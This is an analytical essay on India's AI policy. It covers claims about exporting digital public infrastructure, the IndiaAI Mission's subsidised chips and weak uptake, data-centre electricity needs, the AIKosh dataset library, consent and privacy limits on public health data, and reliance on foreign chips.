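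### What India has exported so far

Bharadwaj writes that India is offering its DPI and low-cost AI models to over 45 countries. He gives no source for the number, and the KPMG paper doesn't contain it. Official figures are lower. Press Information Bureau's *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), a government factsheet from March, counts 24 countries with cooperation agreements, 8 where UPI is live, and over 25 that are "adopting or exploring" MOSIP, an open-source platform for national identity systems. In July a foreign ministry official said 25 countries were running pilots, according to Open Source For You's *MeitY, MEA Drive Global Rollout As 25 Nations Pilot India's DPI* (2026).

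| What is being counted | Countries | How far it has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation agreements on DPI | 24 | Terms for sharing knowledge and trying out systems |
| UPI live abroad | 8 | Working cross-border payments |
| MOSIP identity platform | Over 25 | Anything from interest to adoption |
| Pilots of some part of the DPI | 25 | Trials, with full use under consideration in several |

Sri Lanka is the only country with both an agreement and live UPI, so those two groups together make 31 countries. Adding the MOSIP group could take the total past 45 if at least 15 of its members are new. Bharadwaj's figure may be a fair count of countries that have shown some interest, but it is several times the number with a live Indian payments link. The factsheet lists eight of those, and four of them (France, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) have plenty of alternatives.

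The agreements commit the parties to fairly little. A minister told parliament in July that they provide a framework for training, workshops, feasibility studies and pilots, according to Prokerala's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026). Kenya, one of the 24, signed a further agreement at the time of the New Delhi summit to pilot DigiLocker, which stores official documents on a phone, according to News On AIR's *India and Kenya sign Implementation Framework Agreement for DigiLocker pilot project* (2026). In July 2025 Namibia became the first country to sign a licence for UPI technology, as the Embassy of India, Bern, notes. Eight months later Namibia was not on the Indian government's list of places where UPI was live. Payment systems take time to build, so this doesn't mean the project has failed, but a signed agreement shouldn't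 be counted as a working system.

There is even less evidence of exported AI models. In 2025 Krishnan said that India was willing to share its models with the Global South, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Open Its AI Tools to the Global South* (2025). Since then Bhashini, the government's language-technology programme, has agreed to develop Nepali speech and text data with Kathmandu University, according to Informatics' *International eGov Update July 2026* (2026). In a session at the New Delhi summit, participants discussed Indian-built tools expanding to Rwanda, Ethiopia and Kenya, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. These are sensible first steps, but they fall far short of providing low-cost models for 45 countries.

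### Can India speak for the Global South?

A country that accepts India's offer might exchange one foreign supplier for another. The usual reply is that much of the Indian software is open source, so the recipient can run and change it without permission. The Indian government describes its aim as "not export of a product, but collaboration on architecture and design principles". The open-source argument is good where the recipient has engineers who can maintain the system after the Indian team leaves. It is weaker for licensed technology such as Namibia's, and weaker still for AI, because a Kenyan ministry using an Indian model that runs in India on American chips would depend on India and, indirectly, on the United States.

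Some Indians would advise that ministry to develop its country's own models. Amitabh Kant, a former head of the government's policy institute NITI Aayog, complained at the summit that global companies improve their models with data from the Global South and could then sell them back at high prices. He wants developing countries to build their own, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models*. His argument applies equally to Indian and American companies. The Kathmandu agreement could address his concern if the Nepali university keeps control of the data and can train other models on it.

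Countries in the Global South also disagree about what they want. Mishra notes that India and Brazil signed a joint agreement at the summit despite their different aims. Brazil wants rights-based regulation and clearer duties for large technology companies, while India courts those companies' investment. The Asia Group reports that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance, on 20 February. Mishra says the alliance aims to counter China's dominance in critical minerals. A government that buys most of its equipment from China may wonder how independent an Indian alternative would be. Mishra accepts that India has reasons to work with several powers at once, but thinks it wasted a chance to build an alliance of developing countries.

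India can still supply countries that disagree with it. Malaysia did not endorse the New Delhi declaration but has a DPI agreement, and Kenya can test a document wallet without adopting India's views on regulation. Bharadwaj's phrase "provider of choice" fits this role. Speaking for the Global South is a much larger claim, and countries do not give India that authority by testing or buying its systems. Nigeria and South Africa have neither endorsed the declaration nor signed any of the 24 agreements.

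Finally, public control of a system does not make it safe for the people who depend on it. Critics of Aadhaar, whom Mishra cites, object that people without an Aadhaar number can lose access to food subsidies. The government replies that digital transfers removed fake and duplicate recipients and saved over 4.31 trillion rupees between 2015 and March 2024. Both points can be true, because the savings figure doesn't measure how many genuine recipients also lost their payments. An AI system that screens claims could repeat such errors faster and be harder to question.

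The protections against such errors do not come with the software. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that no Indian statute defines DPI or sets out the safeguards it must have. Indian courts have partly filled the gap, and in 2018 the Supreme Court limited what Aadhaar could be used for, but their rulings do not apply in other countries that adopt an Indian identity platform. India could require basic safeguards, such as a right of appeal and a way to claim benefits when the system fails, as a condition of its help. Some governments would then turn to a less demanding supplier, and India would have to decide whether to accept losing them.

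## Computing power, electricity and public data

An Indian AI system that other countries could adopt would first have to work in India. That requires chips, electricity to run them, and data that developers can legally use. The government has set aside the most money for chips. Bharadwaj's July article with Zahoor covers electricity, and his August article with Shawl covers data. Electricity could become a serious constraint by 2030, but the more immediate problem in late 2026 was that Indian developers were not using enough of the subsidised chips.

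### Chips under the IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission has ₹10,371.92 crore to spend over five years from March 2024. A crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.1 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. Sachdeva, in *Accessing AI Data*, gives the division that the IT ministry reported to parliament:

| Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
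| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Data-centre companies, not the government, buy the chips and bid to rent them out by the hour. The IT ministry (MeitY) admits the successful bidders to a common portal. Universities, researchers, start-ups, small businesses and public bodies can apply for chip time (MeitY, 2025). The government pays 40% of the cost, according to IBEF, which promotes Indian business abroad.

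Suppose a start-up needs 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 72,000 chip-hours. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the lowest bid for an H100 was around ₹140 an hour. At that rate, the full bill would be about ₹10 million. After the subsidy, the start-up would pay about ₹6 million, or $64,000, which a small company with some funding could afford.

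The mission first aimed for 10,000 chips and had reached 38,000 by December 2025, according to PIB, the government's press office. In March 2026 the government reported more than 38,000 from 14 providers, with another 20,000 in process, according to FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* (2026). On 5 November the figure on the government's Digital India site was still "more than 38 thousand". So the pool hardly grew in 2026, and the target of 100,000 by the end of the year, cited by Bharadwaj and Zahoor, is out of reach. Some of these chips may not be running. In June 2025 companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

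Demand is also weak. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," an official told Business Standard in October. Figures given to parliament in August also suggest weak demand. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports 15 providers by then, and 9.3 million chip-hours approved for 237 projects. All 38,000 chips running together could supply that in about ten days. The total may leave out large allocations to model developers, but even ten times as much would occupy the chips for little more than three months.

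Yet BharatGen, which plans a trillion-parameter model, was still waiting for government-backed chips in June, according to ThePrint's *Modi’s high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026). Idle chips elsewhere may not have helped it much, because training a model of that size takes thousands of chips working closely together, and the mission's pool is divided among many companies.

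The government has changed the terms for its next round, which will add 10,000 chips. It will buy five years of chip time in advance and allocate it as users apply. It will probably encourage providers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. The new terms reduce the providers' risk, but taxpayers will bear the cost if the new chips go unused.

### Electricity as the missing pillar

Bharadwaj and Zahoor argue that a country with chips, models and data can still lack the electricity to run AI at scale. They report that data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total demand grew by 3%. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now.

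Gateway House expects India's data-centre capacity to grow from about 1.2 gigawatts to between 4.5 and 10 gigawatts by 2030. The data centres would then use 40 to 57 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Mumbai and Chennai have about three-fifths of the present capacity, which strains their grids. Over 50 gigawatts of renewable capacity was stranded in mid-2025 for lack of transmission lines.

Their main foreign example is China, which spent two decades building up its power industry before AI needed it. When demand came, the government could steer data centres towards cheap electricity in the west of the country. Bharadwaj and Zahoor don't want India to copy the Chinese model, but they do want the planning to start now. Their proposals are:

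- Make energy security a formal part of the IndiaAI Mission.
- Track AI as a separate category of electricity demand.
- Give transmission the same priority as compute.
- Combine renewables and storage with nuclear power, for which India has a target of 100 gigawatts by 2047.
- Choose sites for new AI clusters partly by where power is available.
- Set up a permanent body that brings the IT and power ministries together, as Britain's AI Energy Council does.

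A rough calculation puts the mission's own share of this demand at about 68 megawatts. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 38,000 of them would draw up to 26.6 megawatts. With processors, memory and fans included, Nvidia's own server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, which brings the total to about 48 megawatts. The total reaches 68 megawatts if cooling and electrical losses add 40%. This estimate is probably too high, since many of the chips are of other types and some are idle.

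In 2025, the developer Crusoe planned a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's use. That is nearly 18 times the power India's whole public computing pool needs, and about equal to the capacity Bharadwaj and Zahoor give for all of India's data centres.

Running the pool at 68 megawatts all year would use 0.6 terawatt-hours, at most 1.5% of the demand they expect from Indian data centres in 2030. Planning power for the mission alone would therefore achieve little, because private companies will decide most of the demand. Yotta, one of the mission's providers, plans to order 95,000 Nvidia chips, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). AM Intelligence is planning a 200-megawatt site in Hyderabad, according to Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, plans $8 bn capex* (2026). The people behind AM Intelligence also founded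 Greenko, a renewable-energy company, so some investors evidently agree that access to power is an advantage in AI.

Bharadwaj and Zahoor go too far when they write that electricity, more than silicon, increasingly sets the pace of AI. That may be true in the United States, but India had fewer than 80,000 high-end AI chips in June, according to ThePrint, and by the same arithmetic those chips would need only about 140 megawatts. Even 10 gigawatts of data centres would equal only about 2% of India's installed generating capacity. The difficulty is delivering power to particular places at all hours, which the proposals on transmission, storage and siting address directly. The nuclear target will do little for 2030 because, as Bharadwaj and Zahoor note, nuclear plants take longer to build than AI investment cycles last.

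### Domestic models and the AIKosh library

By August 2026 the mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, according to ANI. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of material, such as text and images, and eight are for small language models. Sarvam AI has released language models of 30 and 105 billion parameters, Gnani.AI has released a model that turns speech directly into speech, and Avataar AI has released a video generator. The larger Sarvam model exceeds the 20 to 50 billion parameters that KPMG described as India's plan, though the gap with the most advanced systems remains wide.

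The developers keep their intellectual property, but the state may take a small share of the company. PIB describes support for up to 25% of a model developer's compute costs through grants and equity. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government was due to receive 1–2% of Sarvam on such terms. That stake would be worth $15–30 million at the company's planned valuation of $1.5 billion.

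AIKosh, the mission's library of data and models, opened in March 2025 with about 300 datasets. It had 7,541 by February 2026, according to PIB, and Sachdeva counted 13,970 on 2 August. Later that month the total passed 15,000, according to SuperKalam's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can download the open datasets. Everyone can see the restricted ones, but users need the contributor's approval to download them. Contributors of private data decide who gets any access.

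Growth in the number of datasets is a poor measure of success. Sachdeva reports 55,706 downloads from AIKosh, about four for each dataset or model in the library. Sachdeva credits AIKosh with supplying data to Sarvam and BharatGen, but notes that the ministry set no targets and that there are no figures on how useful the material has been.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the budget should put data ahead of computing, because computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while good data in Indian languages will not appear by itself. The weak demand for chips supports his argument. But the best models are still expensive to train, because developers use more computing each time, and a team with excellent Marathi recordings still needs chips to train a model on them. Moving even 5% of the compute budget to datasets would more than double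 the datasets budget, which seems worth trying while chips sit unused. However, more money would not settle who may use a hospital's records.

### Three conditions for public data

Bharadwaj and Shawl write that data in a public digital system is not automatically available for AI. They set three conditions for its use: a lawful purpose, fair access for developers, and limits on what the state may do with the results. They state these conditions as principles and do not apply them to a particular record.

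Suppose a woman has a chest X-ray at a public hospital and consents to her doctors viewing it in her digital health record. A start-up then asks for the scan to train software that detects tuberculosis. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows personal data to be used only with consent or for a use that the Act recognises as legitimate. Section 6 requires consent to be for a specified purpose and to cover only the data needed for it. The woman consented only to her doctors viewing the scan, so the hospital would have to ask her again or find another legal ground. If she agrees, the start-up can have the image and the diagnosis, but not her phone number, which it does not need to train the software.

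If she later changes her mind, the hospital can delete her file, but this doesn't remove the file's influence on a model already trained on it. India's official AI guidelines suggest removing such influence through "machine unlearning", which is hard to do reliably. Bharadwaj and Shawl note that the guidelines also leave open how far the Act's exceptions for research extend. The Act's main duties are due to apply from May 2027, under the timetable the government announced in November 2025. In November 2026, Digital India was still advertising workshops to help organisations prepare.

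Suppose thousands of patients consent. The hospital could give all the scans to one large company, or it could list them on AIKosh and approve every qualified team on the same terms. Bharadwaj and Shawl favour broad access wherever sharing is lawful. AIKosh doesn't guarantee broad access, because the hospital still decides who may download a restricted dataset. A data trust might guarantee it if the trust applied the same rules to every applicant. The IT minister said in July that the government was considering a pilot data trust at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad, according to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026).

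The last condition applies when the state wants to analyse the record. The National Health Authority has already supported a competition for AI that helps decide claims under PMJAY, the public health-insurance scheme, and some of the tools have reached the pilot stage, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. Such a tool could check the woman's X-ray against her hospital's claim for payment.

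The Supreme Court's test in the Puttaswamy case allows the state to infringe privacy only if a law permits it, the aim is legitimate and the measure is proportionate. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, and comparing one scan with one claim would probably pass the test if a law authorised it. Searching the patient's whole medical history for signs that she will be expensive to insure would probably be disproportionate. The police would need separate legal authority to search the same records, and their search would also have to pass the test.

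The test is demanding, but a patient can invoke it only if she finds out what happened and can afford to go to court. Bharadwaj and Shawl do not mention that the Act also lets the central government exempt its agencies on grounds such as national security and public order. They ask for "institutional oversight" but don't name a body to provide it. That is the largest gap in their proposal, because AI makes it easy to search millions of records without any patient noticing.

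### Foreign chips and bargaining power

Even if India meets all these conditions, foreign companies will still supply most of the equipment. Shreya Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reports that American firms supplied all 38,000 of the IndiaAI Mission's chips, and considers full sovereignty unrealistic for most countries. India is spending heavily to change this. In July 2026 the cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore (1.27 trillion rupees) for a second semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is twelve times the mission's budget. But a leading Indian project, a 7-nanometre processor at IIT Madras, is not expected before 2028, and the most advanced chips are already several generations ahead.

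Capital is scarce too. ThePrint reports that several large investors turned Sarvam down before it put together a funding round of about $300 million. The planned Hyderabad site alone will cost over $8 billion, seven times the mission's budget. Around the time of the New Delhi summit, companies announced more than $200 billion for AI infrastructure, but foreign cloud providers will build and run most of that capacity. About a third of Indian government systems already run on foreign clouds. The woman's X-ray could be stored in line with every Indian rule and still be on a server that an American company controls. In 2025 Microsoft cited sanctions when it cut off Nayara Energy, a Russian-backed Indian refiner, from the refiner's own data for about a week.

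Joshi therefore recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds strength in some areas and spreads its dependence among several partners. The example is an agreement for G42, a state-linked technology group from the United Arab Emirates, to set up a supercomputer in India. The funding is Emirati, the American company Cerebras is a partner, and Indian rules govern the data. Money alone did not secure the Emirates' access to computing power in 2023, when American export restrictions pushed them to reduce their reliance on Chinese technology. They have since made that access more secure by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms.

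India has less capital but a much larger market, and reliable electricity would give foreign companies another reason to build there. Bharadwaj and Zahoor's energy proposals could therefore strengthen India's bargaining position even if it never becomes self-reliant. The supercomputer would create a different risk. G42 reportedly plans to own and operate such facilities, so decisions in Abu Dhabi or Washington could interrupt the service even though India would set the rules for data.

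The best reply to Joshi's case against full self-reliance is that India can bargain better if it has something to fall back on. If a foreign supplier withdraws, an agency running Sarvam's model on an Indian company's machines can keep a farmers' helpline open, perhaps with worse answers. An export ban can cut off a foreign cloud service the same day. Chips already in India would keep working, though they would be outdated within a few years. Engineers who have trained a 105-billion-parameter model can also better judge what a foreign company is selling. Partial capacity gives India these benefits without requiring a domestic chip industry or a rival to the best American model.

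The benefit depends on Indian agencies using domestic systems before an emergency. That is difficult because Indian competitors struggle to match foreign companies' prices. Google sells Gemini from ₹199 a month, and OpenAI has offered ChatGPT Go free for a year. The government could use some of the chip time it is about to buy to run everyday public services on Indian models. Developers would get steady customers, and ministries would learn which services the models can handle.
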